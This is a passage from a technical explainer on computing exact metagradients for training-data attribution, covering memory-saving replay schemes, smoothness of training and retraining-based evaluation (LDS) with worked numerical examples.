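The sums match the values we found earlier by carrying derivatives forwards. The backward pass also gives the scores for a weight that acts at only one step, which are the contributions in each row. It also gives the derivative of the prediction with respect to the starting value of θ, which is the final sensitivity of 0.25. This agrees with the coin-toss version of the model, in which moving the start from −1 to 1 raised the prediction by 0.5, or 0.25 per unit.

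With more parameters, item 5 involves the Hessian, which the software again never writes out in full. It multiplies each number in the new state by the corresponding sensitivity, adds up the products, and differentiates the sum with respect to the old state and the data weights. Because the sum is a single number, reverse mode takes little computation. The data weights add little to this, because an example contributes directly only at steps whose batch includes it.

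Step-wise differentiation still stores every state. Maclaurin and colleagues considered a network whose parameters take up 1 GB and change tens of thousands of times during training, so storing every version would take tens of terabytes.

### Adam's larger state

Most language models train with Adam, an algorithm that adapts the step size for each parameter separately. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, m for the gradient g and v for its square. One step updates both and then moves the parameters:

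m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero: at step t, m̂ is m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ is v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). (The formula that Ilyas and Engstrom print for this update doesn't match the standard definition and looks like a misprint.)

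The state now consists of θ, m and v, so it is three times as large. For a model with a billion parameters, at four bytes per number, one state takes 12 GB, and the 1,001 states of a 1,000-step run take about 12 TB.

The sensitivity also has three parts. The parts for m and v start at zero, since the measurement depends only on the final parameters, but they become nonzero as the calculation moves backwards. We can't leave them out, because an example continues to affect training through the averages after its batch has passed. If β₁ is 0.9, 10% of the example's gradient enters m immediately, and 9% is still there one step later.

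Under Adam, apart from the effect of ε, the scores of all the training examples must add up to zero, so an example can have a positive score only if others have negative ones. This is because multiplying every data weight by the same factor multiplies m and √v by that factor too, so it cancels in their ratio and training doesn't change. Under plain gradient descent, the scores don't have to add up to zero. In the two-example model they add up to 0.5, because raising both weights together acts like a higher learning rate and takes θ closer to 1.

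### REPLAY

If training is deterministic, we can recreate any state by rerunning the steps from an earlier saved state. For example, saving every second state halves the storage but requires rerunning half the steps. Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm applies this idea repeatedly.

For example, REPLAY can split a run of 1,000 steps into ten segments of 100 and save only the state at the start of each segment (states 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900). To work backwards through the last segment, it reruns training from state 900 and saves every tenth state, from 900 to 990. It then reruns from state 990 and saves every state up to 999, which gives it the ten consecutive states it needs to differentiate the last ten steps as before. It deletes those ten states, recreates 980 to 989 from state 980, and continues. After finishing the segment, it goes back to state 800 and repeats the process.

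The saved states form a tree in which every branch splits into k smaller ones, with k = 10 here. The tree has log_k T levels, or three for 1,000 steps. REPLAY stores at most k states per level, so storage is of order k log_k T, which is about 30 states instead of 1,001. With Adam and a billion parameters, that is 360 GB instead of 12 TB. Each level requires rerunning roughly the whole of training once, in pieces. Together with the original run, this makes 1 + log_k T runs, or four in the example. (Saving the first ten states during the original run would make one of the four unnecessary.)

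The user chooses k to balance storage against computation. For a run of 1,000 steps, the formulas give:

| k | States stored at once | Runs of training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 20 | about 11 |
| 10 | about 30 | 4 |
| 32 | about 64 | about 3 |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 | 2 |

Storage grows very slowly with the length of training. With k = 10, a million steps would need about 60 stored states and seven runs, with twice the storage and twice as many reruns as a thousand steps.

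Recomputing a value instead of storing it is an old computing technique called rematerialization. Engstrom and colleagues describe REPLAY as a special case of it, and believe they are the first to use this version for metagradients. A decade earlier, Maclaurin and colleagues had considered saving some states and recomputing the rest, but judged that this would take too much memory for large networks trained for thousands of steps.

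*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library with the first open-source implementation of the method from *MAGIC*. Besides the original scheme, the library offers one in which computation is proportional to the number of steps, with no logarithmic factor, and storage grows with its square root. One way to achieve this in a 1,000-step run is to save about every 32nd state and then recreate each stretch of 32 steps once. REPLAY scales in the same way if k is the square root of T, so the practical difference between the two schemes may be small. For a fine-tuning run of a few thousand steps, disk space is usually easier to find than the compute for several more training runs, which favours storing more states.

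### Why a replay must repeat training exactly

REPLAY gives the right answer only if each rerun reproduces the original states. Suppose a rerun of the two-example model reached θ = 0.6 after the first step, instead of 0.5. The second step's contributions would then be 0.35 and −0.15, and the sums would be 0.60 and −0.15. These sums aren't the metagradient of either run, because they combine a state from one run with the final sensitivity from the other.

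Every rerun therefore has to use the same starting parameters, the same data order and the same data augmentation, which is the random cropping or flipping of images to make a training set more varied. Some training methods also switch off random parts of the network, and a rerun has to switch off the same parts at the same steps. Recording the random seeds is usually enough to reproduce all of this.

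Hardware arithmetic is harder to control because computers round after every operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but training can amplify them over many steps. A replay therefore needs operations that add numbers in a fixed order, which can be slower, and preferably the same type of hardware and software versions.

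These requirements limit which models an exact metagradient can explain. If a developer didn't record the data order, or trained with operations that vary from run to run, nobody can replay the run that produced the model. The developer can only train a new model under controlled conditions and explain that one. The library by Quirke and colleagues trains the model itself, with a deterministic training program, and saves what the backward pass will need. Quirke and colleagues point out that models such as Llama and Qwen are public only in their final form, so outsiders can apply the method only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

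### Running training backwards

Maclaurin and colleagues tried to avoid saving any states by reversing the training steps. Plain gradient descent is hard to reverse because undoing a step requires adding back the gradient, which was computed at the old parameters we are trying to find.

Gradient descent with momentum doesn't have this problem. It keeps a velocity for each parameter. At each step it multiplies the velocity by a factor γ, such as 0.9, subtracts a fraction of the new gradient, and then moves the parameters by the velocity times the learning rate. Since the final state includes the velocity, we can subtract the last movement to get the previous parameters. We can then compute the gradient there, add back the same fraction of it, and divide by γ to get the previous velocity. Repeating this recovers each earlier state, back to the start of training.

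This would work with exact arithmetic, but Maclaurin and colleagues report that in practice it "fails utterly". Multiplying the velocity by 0.9 and rounding the result destroys a little information at each step. When the steps are reversed, dividing by 0.9 enlarges every error by 11%, which alone magnifies an error nearly 38,000 times over 100 steps. The reconstructed run ends far from the real starting point, and the numbers usually overflow.

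More careful rounding can't fix this, because training itself discards information. A good training algorithm should arrive at much the same place from many different starting points, so it's impossible to tell from the end point where training started. In the two-example model, starting points 2 apart end up 0.5 apart after two steps, and would be about two millionths apart after 20.

They saved exactly the information that rounding destroys. Multiplying by 0.5 shifts a binary number one place to the right and drops the last bit, so they saved that bit. When γ is closer to 1, each step loses less than one bit, and they packed these fractions of a bit together. At γ = 0.9, this takes about 0.15 bits per parameter per step on average. Storing a new 32-bit number for each parameter at every step would take about 200 times as much memory.

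For a 1,000-step run, this comes to about 152 bits per parameter, or less than five 32-bit numbers. That is less than REPLAY needs with k = 10, and it requires only one pass back through the steps. But the storage grows in proportion to the length of training, so REPLAY stores less for very long runs.

The larger obstacle is that the method requires special arithmetic. Maclaurin and colleagues represented parameters and velocities as 64-bit integers, which let them recover every bit. Engstrom and colleagues note that current large-scale training doesn't support such fixed-precision formats, and that the method doesn't work with algorithms that aren't reversible, including plain gradient descent. Maclaurin and colleagues expected their technique to extend to Adam, but demonstrated it only for gradient descent with momentum, on small networks and over hundreds of steps at most.

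### Making each backward step cheaper

REPLAY reduces the number of saved states, but differentiating even one training step of a large model takes a lot of memory. The step already includes a backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss. Differentiating the step in reverse mode requires a second backward pass through the first, and the software has to keep the intermediate results of both.

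MixFlow-MG, a method from Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, avoids much of this storage by using the symmetry of the Hessian. The Hessian's entry for parameters 3 and 7 is the same as its entry for 7 and 3, so multiplying the sensitivity by the Hessian from the left gives the same numbers as multiplying from the right. Forward mode can do the second calculation by moving the parameters an infinitesimal distance in the direction of the sensitivity and tracking how the gradient changes. The result is exact, and the software no longer needs to store the intermediate results of the inner backward pass.

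They tested this on language models with 57 to 306 million parameters and three kinds of metaparameter: learning rates, starting parameters and the weights of training examples. In about 80% of configurations, the memory for intermediate results fell by roughly 75% or more, and the largest reductions exceeded 90%. The median reduction in time was 12%. Larger models benefited more. In a separate series of models with up to 16 billion parameters, the memory reduction levelled off at about 90% on graphics processors and 96% on Google's chips.

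These percentages cover only the memory used within a step, not the saved states. The main tests differentiated through just two, four or eight training steps, because the method comes from meta-learning, where people often tune a learner after a few updates. A run of thousands of steps would still need REPLAY or something like it. The two methods should work together, since MixFlow-MG changes how the software differentiates each step and REPLAY changes how it retrieves the states. The time saving is modest, so combining them would mainly let larger models fit in memory.

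### The cost of one query

Ilyas and Engstrom say that computing an exact metagradient in practice takes three to five times as long as training the model once. Their example is ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Training makes twelve passes through 50,000 images in batches of 1,000, for a total of 600 steps. Computing the metagradient for one test image took about 15 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

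Part of this computation is unavoidable. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that a backward pass over a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one. Replays add to this, so a total of three to five training runs probably means there were few replays, which is feasible when the states are small. The software also slows the calculation. Standard training relies on optimised routines for operations such as attention, but Engstrom and colleagues had no equivalents for double backward passes. Their implementation also needed 32-bit arithmetic or a close substitute, whereas developers often train large models with 16-bit numbers to save time. For a model trained with 16-bit numbers, the metagradient would describe a slightly different run with more precise arithmetic.

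The whole backward pass must also be repeated for each query, because a new measurement has a different sensitivity at the final state. Later work has found ways for queries to share a replay. At 15 minutes each, the 50 test images that Ilyas and Engstrom used would take more than twelve hours. They found their method faster than the leading approximate methods for a single query, but the approximate methods can reuse most of their work for further queries and soon need less computation overall.

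Exact metagradients for language models are most practical in fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues used them to study where a model with 7 billion parameters got its knowledge of biosecurity. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, so each saved state was small. Their batch size implies that training took only about 1,000 steps. But if pretraining a large model takes two months on a cluster, explaining one behaviour exactly would occupy the same cluster for six to ten months, and with standard training the resulting metagradient often isn't both finite and useful.

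## Making the training run smooth enough to differentiate

A correctly computed metagradient can still be useless for explaining a model if tiny changes early in training grow into large ones by the end. The derivative is then accurate only for extremely small changes to the run, and removing even one example is far too large a change. How fast changes grow depends on the training recipe, so people often have to alter the recipe before they can get usable metagradients.

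### How small changes explode

Each step of the backward pass multiplies the sensitivity by 1 − (learning rate × curvature), which was 0.5 in the two-example model. The curvature there is 2, so a learning rate of 1.5 would make the factor 1 − 3 = −2. Every training step would then overshoot the minimum and land twice as far away on the other side, and over twenty steps a small change in θ would grow about a millionfold.

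In that model the prediction also explodes, to about minus one million, so it isn't worth explaining. A real network can be harder to diagnose because its curvature varies from place to place, and its parameters can stay in a sensible range while the sensitivities explode.

With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent on a one-parameter loss with slope 4θ² − 3θ turns θ into 4θ(1 − θ) at each step. If θ starts between 0 and 1, it stays there. Twenty steps from 0.3 lead to 0.94, but twenty steps from 0.300001 lead to 0.03. The exact derivative of the final θ with respect to its starting value, at 0.3, is about −536,000. This implies that raising the starting value by 0.00001 would lower the final θ by more than 5, which is impossible because θ stays between 0 and 1.

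Mathematicians call this behaviour chaos. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) studied it in computations that repeat a step many times, such as physics simulations and neural network training. If the Jacobians of the steps usually stretch some direction by a factor above 1, their product tends to grow exponentially, and so does the derivative.

In one experiment, they trained a small digit classifier using an update rule that was itself a neural network, and varied that rule's parameters. With few training steps, the classifier's loss changed smoothly as the parameters changed. With more steps, it became jagged in places, although the run contained no randomness. The loss stayed flat along many of the directions in which they varied the parameters, and they picked the direction they plotted from ten candidates to highlight the instability.

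Engstrom and colleagues had the same trouble when they applied REPLAY to standard training routines. The metagradients were often plus or minus infinity, which computers return when a number exceeds the format's limit, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 32-bit numbers. Lee and colleagues ran into overflow with their 86-million-parameter language model even though the metagradient was growing by only 0.4–0.5% per step. At that rate it passes the limit after roughly 20,000 of the 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores weren't finite at the end.

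Lee and colleagues removed the infinities by capping the size of the metagradient during the backward pass, which leaves the trained model unchanged. But the capped scores were still poor predictors of the retraining results. Their rank correlation with those results was about 0.2 in each of two runs, and with twelve retrained models per run, Lee and colleagues couldn't distinguish that from chance.

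Lowering the learning rate helps where the curvature is large and positive. In the two-example model, any learning rate between 0 and 1 keeps the factor between −1 and 1. But where the loss curves downwards, the curvature is negative and the factor exceeds 1 at every learning rate. For example, a curvature of −5 and a learning rate of 0.001 give a factor of 1.005. A smaller learning rate brings the factor closer to 1, but training then usually needs more steps.

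In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how the learning rate affects the accuracy of predictions. They predicted how the loss would change if one training step left out one example, and compared this with the change after retraining. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation rose from 0.21 at a learning rate of 0.001 to 0.79 at 0.00001. For a language model with about a billion parameters, it rose from 0.28 to 0.67 when they made the learning rate twelve times smaller. They conclude that the learning rate and the number of remaining steps govern the error of a first-order prediction, though some of the error may come from their method's approximation of the Hessian. A model trained at a hundredth of the learning rate also learns less unless it trains for longer.

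### Measuring metasmoothness

Metasmoothness is how little the metagradient changes when the metaparameters change slightly. It resembles a concept in optimization theory, where a function is β-smooth at a point if its gradient there differs from the gradient at any other point by at most β times the distance between the two points. Checking every other point is infeasible here because each point requires a training run. Also, if two metagradients differed, the cause could be either the training or an error in the differentiation. Engstrom and colleagues therefore devised a measure that needs three training runs and no metagradients.

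Choose a direction v in which to change the metaparameters, and a small step h. The finite-difference slope of the measurement f at z is

Δ(z) = (f(z + hv) − f(z)) / h,

and the measure is how fast this slope changes:

S = |Δ(z + hv) − Δ(z)| / h.

A small S means that training is smooth in that direction. In the two-example model, leaving the weight of a as a symbol gives a final prediction of 0.875w_a − 0.125w_a². With h = 0.1:

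| Weight of a | Final prediction | Slope to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.6125 |
| 1.1 | 0.81125 | 0.5875 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | |

The slope falls by 0.025 over a distance of 0.1, so S is 0.25. This affects how well the metagradient explains the effect of removing a. The metagradient of 0.625 predicts that the model would end at 0.75 − 0.625 = 0.125, but retraining without a gives 0. The error of 0.125 is half of S. With a learning rate of 1.5, S is 9 after the same two steps, and the error is 4.5.

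For a large network, S is hard to interpret (is 200 a lot?), and it depends on the measurement, which a practitioner may not have chosen yet. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also define an empirical version that compares the trained parameters themselves. We train with metaparameters z, z + hv and z + 2hv. For each parameter, we check whether it moved in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. Agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as −1. The score is the average of these, weighted by how far each parameter moved between the first run and the third. Here is an invented case with three parameters:

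| Parameter | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Agreement | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.09 | +1 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 | −1 | 0.02 |
| Third | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.29 | +1 | 0.09 |

The score is (0.09 − 0.02 + 0.09) / 0.20 = 0.8. Scores range from −1 to 1, and unlike with S, a higher score means smoother training. In a network with many parameters, we would expect a score near 0 if the three runs ended in unrelated places.

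The empirical score detects when the slope changes sign, but not when only its size changes. In the two-example model with a learning rate of 1.5, raising the weight of a from 1 to 1.1 and then 1.2 lowers the final θ from −3 to −3.795 and then −4.68. The score is a perfect 1, even though S is 36 times as large as before.

### What makes training smoother

Engstrom and colleagues tried different training recipes for ResNet-9, the small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The metaparameters were the pixels of 1,000 randomly chosen training images, about three million numbers. For each recipe, they changed these pixels in a random direction and computed the empirical score.

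Standard training recipes weren't metasmooth. Three changes consistently raised the score: making the network wider, scaling down its final outputs, and placing normalization layers before each nonlinearity instead of after it. Normalization layers rescale the values inside the network to a standard mean and spread, and a nonlinearity is a function that lets the network learn more than straight-line relationships. The batch size also affected the score.

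The smoothest training recipes came close to the best accuracy, though the most accurate recipes weren't always smooth. The smooth recipe that Engstrom and colleagues used for a later experiment reached 92.4%, compared with 92.8% for a standard one.

A further test checked whether the score predicts how useful metagradients are. For each recipe, it used metagradients to alter the training images so that the model's validation loss would rise. This worked better for smoother recipes. The result is good evidence that smoothness makes metagradients more useful for tuning, but weaker evidence that it does so for explanation, which needs more accuracy.

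The paper doesn't explain why each change works, but there are plausible reasons for some of them. The smooth recipe replaced max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, with an average. Under max pooling, a slight change in the parameters can change which value is largest, making the gradient jump. The recipe also scaled the outputs down to roughly a tenth, which makes them respond less to each parameter and should reduce the curvature of the loss.

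Adam also causes a problem because it divides by √v̂ + ε, where v̂ is the average squared gradient. The slope of √v̂ is 1/(2√v̂), which grows without limit as v̂ approaches zero, and the ε outside the root doesn't change that. Adding a second constant inside the root limits the slope. Ilyas and Engstrom used 10⁻⁶ when they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. That constant keeps the slope at or below 500.

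Too large a constant prevents learning. If v̂ is 10⁻¹⁰, adding 10⁻⁶ to it makes the update about 100 times smaller. When Lee and colleagues strengthened this kind of damping to stabilise their full training run, the model solved none of 200 arithmetic problems, down from 189. Engstrom and colleagues found that training also became less smooth when the constant was much too large or the peak learning rate was far above or below the one they chose.

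Because these effects are hard to predict, a practitioner has to measure them:

1. Fix all the randomness in training, and choose a random direction in which to change the data weights or other metaparameters.
2. Train three times, at zero, one and two steps in that direction, and compute the empirical score. Record the accuracy as well.
3. Change one item from the menu: width, batch size, normalization, pooling, output scale, learning rate, or the constant in Adam.
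4. Measure again, and keep the change if the score improves and the accuracy is still acceptable.
5. Repeat until the training is smooth enough, then compute the metagradient for that recipe.

Every option requires three more training runs, which is practical for ResNet-9 but not for pretraining a large language model. The score also covers only one direction from one starting point, though Engstrom and colleagues found that this was enough to predict how well metagradients worked for tuning.

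### Starting the attribution later

Ilyas and Engstrom suggest a simpler workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps first, treat the result as the starting point, and differentiate only through the rest. They found this was enough to make training smooth. Fine-tuning already has this advantage because it starts from a trained model.

The scores then omit the data's effect in the initial steps. If we start after the first step of the two-example model, example a scores 0.375 instead of 0.625, while b still scores −0.125. So a appears three times as influential as b, rather than five times as it was over the whole run. If a language model trains on each document only once, the documents in the initial steps get no score. The omission can be large in short runs, since a few hundred steps would be a third or more of ResNet-9's 600.

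Another option is to explain one stretch of training at a time. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses this approach to choose data weights, differentiating through segments of training instead of the whole run. Lee and colleagues continued training a 152-million-parameter model for 100 steps from each of four saved points. Within these windows, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was at least 0.86. In their smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when they extended a window to 400 steps, although the batch size also changed.

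A gradient computed over a short window of training misses the effects an example had on the model through later training steps. Metz and colleagues describe the same drawback in truncated backpropagation, which cuts a long computation into pieces and drops the longest products of Jacobians. The drawback matters more for some tasks than for others. When they trained a simulated four-legged robot, gradients through all 400 steps of the simulation failed completely, and truncated gradients worked only within a narrow range of truncation lengths.

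### Explaining a modified model

Changing the training recipe produces a different model. Suppose a hospital wants to know why its classifier mistook a scar for a tumour. If the developer retrains the classifier with a smoother recipe and computes metagradients for that version, the scores apply to the new model, which may not make the same mistake. Metz and colleagues raise a similar concern about making chaotic systems better behaved. Someone who only wants an accurate language model can choose an architecture that is easier to optimize, but someone who simulates physics wants physics, "not a non-chaotic version of physics". Explaining an existing model is closer to the physics case.

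Ilyas and Engstrom reply that the alternative to smooth training is no explanation at all. Nearly all attribution methods are additive, meaning they give each example a score and predict the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. If training isn't smooth, doubling a small change in a weight may not come close to doubling its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom conclude that no additive predictor can work well on such a training routine, so they restrict their method to smooth ones. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption in their follow-up work.

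The reply holds for cases like the 4θ(1 − θ) example, where small changes have effects as large as any we might want to predict. But a function can be jagged on a fine scale and simple on a coarse one. Suppose the measurement is a sum of separate contributions, one per example, plus a wobble that never exceeds 0.001 in size but oscillates extremely fast as the weights change. The metagradient could be in the thousands, depending on where in the wobble the weights lie. Yet adding up the contributions would predict the effect of every removal to within 0.002. Differentiation won't find this additive predictor, but someone could estimate it by retraining on many subsets of the data.

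Averaging can also restore smoothness. When Metz and colleagues averaged the jagged loss from their classifier experiment over small random changes to the update rule, the result was smooth. So even when no additive predictor works for a single run, one may work for the average over many seeds.

The reply also doesn't establish that scores from the smooth model apply to the original. The evidence is mixed. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to corrupt 1,000 of 40,000 training images, which lowered their smooth classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. The same images lowered a standard classifier's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, so most of the damage carried over. But this is the combined effect of many altered images on overall accuracy, which could carry over even if the scores of individual examples did not.

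Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and found that the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Broader patterns did recur, such as which kinds of arithmetic text had the strongest effects. The changes to batch size and optimizer resemble the ones that make training smoother, so a developer probably can't use a smoothed model to identify the individual documents behind the original model's mistake. But a new seed changed the rankings too, so a copy trained with the unmodified recipe would be no better. The developer can avoid this problem only by using a smooth recipe from the start and deploying the resulting model, which would have lowered ResNet-9's accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points.

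## Checking the scores by retraining

A metagradient becomes a testable prediction when we use it to estimate the effect of removing training data. Removing an example lowers its data weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is minus the example's score. For a set of examples, the predictions add up:

predicted change = −(sum of the scores of the removed examples).

The scores are the same whichever examples we remove. As Chen and colleagues point out, one metagradient therefore gives a prediction for every subset of the training data. To check a prediction, we retrain the model without that subset.

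The two-example model has scores of 0.625 for a and −0.125 for b. We have already compared the prediction for a with retraining, and can now add b:

| Removed example | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| b | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| a | −0.625 | −0.75 |

The forecast for b is exact because the model's output changes linearly with b's weight. The forecast for a is too small by a sixth because the output curves slightly as a's weight changes. Both forecasts have the right sign, and they correctly rank a far above b. Whether that is good enough depends on how the scores will be used, and most published tests check only whether the forecasts are in the right order.

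### The linear datamodeling score

The standard test of this kind is the LDS. For a single query, it works like this:

1. Choose a drop fraction, such as 1%, and draw many random subsets of that size from the training set.
2. For each subset, set the weights of its examples to 0 and retrain. To test single-model attribution, keep all the randomness in training the same.
3. Record the measurement on each retrained model.
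4. Predict each of these measurements by taking the original model's measurement and subtracting the scores of the removed examples.
5. Rank the retrained models by their predicted measurements, and then by their actual ones.
6. Compute the correlation between the two rankings.

With several queries, the last step is to average their scores.

Suppose the measurement is a classifier's loss on one test image, and this loss is 2.00 after training on the full data. We retrain the classifier five times, leaving out a different set of ten training images each time.

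| Model | Sum of removed scores | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.70 | 1.74 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 1.97 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 2.10 | 2.08 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | −0.40 | 2.40 | 2.31 | 5 | 5 |

If there are no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Models 2 and 3 have swapped places, so the sum of d² is 2, and the LDS is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A perfect ranking would score 1, an unrelated one about 0, and a reversed one −1.

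Five models are far too few for a real test, since a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.9 or more one time in 24. With 300 models, the correlation for random scores would rarely fall outside about ±0.12 on any one query. But 300 training runs take as much compute as 60 to 100 exact metagradients, each of which takes as much as three to five runs. The only saving is that the same retrained models can be used for every query.

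A rank correlation can't detect scores of the wrong size. If we multiplied every score in the example by ten, the predicted loss for model 1 would be −1.00, which is impossible for a classifier's loss, but the LDS would still be 0.9. It also can't detect an error that all the scores share. Adding 0.02 to every score would lower all five predictions by 0.2 and leave their order unchanged. But an image with a true score of −0.01 would then have a score of +0.01 and seem to raise the loss when it really lowers it.

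Suppose we use each of two lists of scores to predict the effects of removing random subsets of equal size. Chen and colleagues prove that the ordinary correlation between the two sets of predictions equals the correlation between the two lists. So to the extent that effects add up, the LDS measures whether a method has found the right pattern of scores across the training set. Showing that the values themselves are right takes further evidence, such as a plot of predicted against actual losses.

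### How well exact metagradients predict

Ilyas and Engstrom tested exact metagradients in three settings.

| Model | Training data | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch | 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | Loss on each of 50 test photographs |
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters), fine-tuned | 4,608 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia text | Loss on each of 50 other passages |
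| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | About 270,000 instructions with answers | Loss on each of 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects |

They compared the results with TRAK and EK-FAC, two leading methods that approximate the metagradient without following the training run step by step. The CIFAR-10 rank correlations given earlier (0.96 for the exact metagradient and 0.25 for the best earlier method) are LDS values at a drop fraction of 1%. At the same drop fraction on Gemma-2B, the exact metagradient had an LDS of 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. On GPT-2, the exact metagradient's LDS was also close to 1 when the drop fraction was small.

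The exact scores were also about the right size. For a randomly chosen query in each setting, Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted losses against actual losses, and the exact metagradient's predictions nearly matched. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by at least a factor of ten and had to be rescaled to fit on the same plot.

The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier methods, though. Ilyas and Engstrom say that such methods predict how a training recipe behaves on average, but the test was of predictions for one particular run. This difference may explain some of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96, but the published figures don't show how much.

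In all three settings, the exact metagradient's predictions got worse as the drop fraction rose towards 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom take the near-perfect results at 1% as a sign that their method is in some sense optimal among linear predictors, and attribute the decline to curvature. The optimality claim seems right for small removals. For large ones, additive scores fitted to models retrained at the same drop fraction might well predict better than the metagradient, which is a slope measured at the full training set.

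In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published new measurements of the exact metagradient, using 300 retrained models and 500 queries. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.91 at a drop fraction of 1% and 0.78 at 5%, averaged over ten random seeds. They also fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They measured the loss on the token that follows a held-out passage, and the LDS was above 0.99 at both drop fractions.

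So the same method came close to perfection in one setting and fell well short of it in another. The training runs differed in several ways:

| | CIFAR-10, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 2026 | TinyStories, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Untrained network | Untrained network | Pretrained model |
| Passes through the data | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Training steps | 600 | 2,000 | 256 |
| Examples removed at 1% | 500 | 500 | 20 |
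| LDS at 1% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

The most likely explanation is how far training moves the model. If the data change the parameters only slightly, their effects interact little, and adding them up works well. In the two-example model, lowering the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.025 reduces the error in the prediction for removing *a* from 17% of the true change to 1.3%. The fine-tuning on TinyStories was short and used a peak learning rate of 0.000005, 120 times lower than in the same model's pretraining.

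Fine-tuning alone may not be enough to keep the predictions accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned GPT-2 with a peak learning rate 160 times the one for TinyStories, and their predictions got worse as they removed more data. This fits the experiments by Deng and colleagues, in which lower learning rates led to more accurate predictions.

The difference between the two CIFAR-10 results is harder to explain, because both used versions of ResNet-9. The 2026 run had more than three times as many steps as the 2025 run. The 2025 recipe also scaled the network's outputs down to 4%, one of the changes that make training smoother, and the 2026 recipe does not list this scaling. Either difference could explain the drop from 0.96 to 0.91, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

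Rounding errors are a less likely cause. They should matter most for queries that the training data barely affect, because the real changes there are tiny. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries by the overall size of their scores, which spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. At a drop fraction of 1%, the LDS was 0.92 for the quarter with the largest scores and 0.88 for the quarter with the smallest. Since even the strongly affected queries reach only 0.92, most of the shortfall must have another source. The further fall to 0.78 at a drop fraction of 5% suggests curvature.

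The TinyStories result is also less impressive than it looks, because predictions tend to be best in the settings where there is least to explain. Before fine-tuning, the model had already trained twice on 896,000 passages from the same collection. The scores explain only what another 2,048 passages added at a very low learning rate. The model learned grammar, vocabulary and how stories go almost entirely in pretraining, and none of the pretraining data have scores.

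### Changing the data as the scores advise

Removing a random 1% of the examples is a fairly gentle test. The sample contains helpful and harmful examples in roughly the usual proportions, so their effects partly cancel and the retrained model is much like the original. Selecting data by score is more drastic, because it keeps thousands of examples with good scores and drops thousands with bad ones, and these changes all push the model in the same direction. It also favours examples whose scores are, by chance, too good. If the model improves anyway, the scores must contain real information about the data.

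Engstrom and colleagues built a method for selecting training data on this idea. Each candidate example has a count, which is the number of copies of it in the training set. The method then repeats a loop:

1. Start with a random selection of the candidates.
2. Train a model on the current selection.
3. Choose one training step, and compute the metagradient of the loss on a set of target examples with respect to a small extra weight on every candidate at that step.
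4. Pick a random fraction of the candidates. Add one copy of each candidate whose extra weight would lower the loss, and remove one copy of each whose extra weight would raise it. No count can go below zero.
5. Return to item 2 with the new selection.

The extra weight can vary continuously, unlike a count. It also gives a score to candidates with a count of zero, which an ordinary data weight can't do because those candidates appear in no batch and there is nothing to multiply. However, the score describes the effect of a tiny addition at one moment, while the method uses it to decide about full copies used throughout training.

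To illustrate one round of the loop in the two-example model, suppose we want the prediction at x = 1 to be 2. The loss to reduce is then ½(θ − 2)², which is 0.78 at θ = 0.75. At the second training step, extra weight on a raises θ at a rate of 0.375 and extra weight on b lowers it at a rate of 0.125, so more of a would reduce the loss and more of b would increase it. If the random pick includes both, a's count goes from one to two and b's from one to zero. Both counts change by one because the method uses only the sign of each score, not its size. Retraining gives θ = 1.5 and a loss of 0.125.

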